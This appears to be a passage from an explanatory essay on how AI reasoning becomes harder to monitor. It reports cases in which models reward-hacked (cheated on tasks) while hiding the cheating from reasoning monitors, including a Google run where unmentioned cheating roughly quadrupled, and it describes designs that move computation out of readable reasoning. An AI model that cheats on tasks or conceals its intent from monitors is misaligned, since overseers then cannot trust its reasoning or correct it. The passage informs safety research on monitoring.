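If the signs of cheating are a good guide to how often the model cheated, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
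| Cheating that the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Cheating that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. The words also became rarer much faster than the cases in which the model mentioned cheating, perhaps because its descriptions of cheating became shorter or milder.

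Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which may have resulted from more RL in environments that rewarded cheating.

OpenAI had produced the same pattern deliberately. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that the company's researchers rewarded a model for cheating while punishing it for reasoning openly about the cheating, and the model learned to cheat in ways that the monitor missed. Google's case is more worrying in one respect, because nobody meant to punish the reasoning. Developers can cause this damage by mistake when they connect a grader to a model's output, and they may not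 notice, since the model seems more honest.

Some models may also be better able to hide what they are doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. No one knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. A high score makes a model's readable reasoning weaker evidence of what it is doing, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

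Reasoning may become hard to read even when developers leave it alone. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 was notably hard to follow, and OpenAI never explained why. Its later models have been easier to read, so more RL doesn't always make reasoning less readable, and the way developers train a model seems to matter as well as the amount of training.

A change in a model's design could have a larger effect. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), it lets the model work outside the step-by-step thinking that most reasoning models use. Such designs generally repeat some of the model's internal calculations before it writes the next token, so more of the work can happen without appearing in words. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*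 (2026) notes that no one had reported a loss of readability in Astra. Silver and Sutton would probably see such designs as progress, since they expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how such decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors usually read both an agent's reasoning and its actions, so they could still check the actions if the reasoning became useless. In Google's run, the solutions contained signs of cheating that the model hadn't mentioned. Checking actions works for code, where a reviewer can see that a program only appears to pass its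 tests. It is much harder with advice or a long-term plan, where a bad action can look like a good one until the results arrive.
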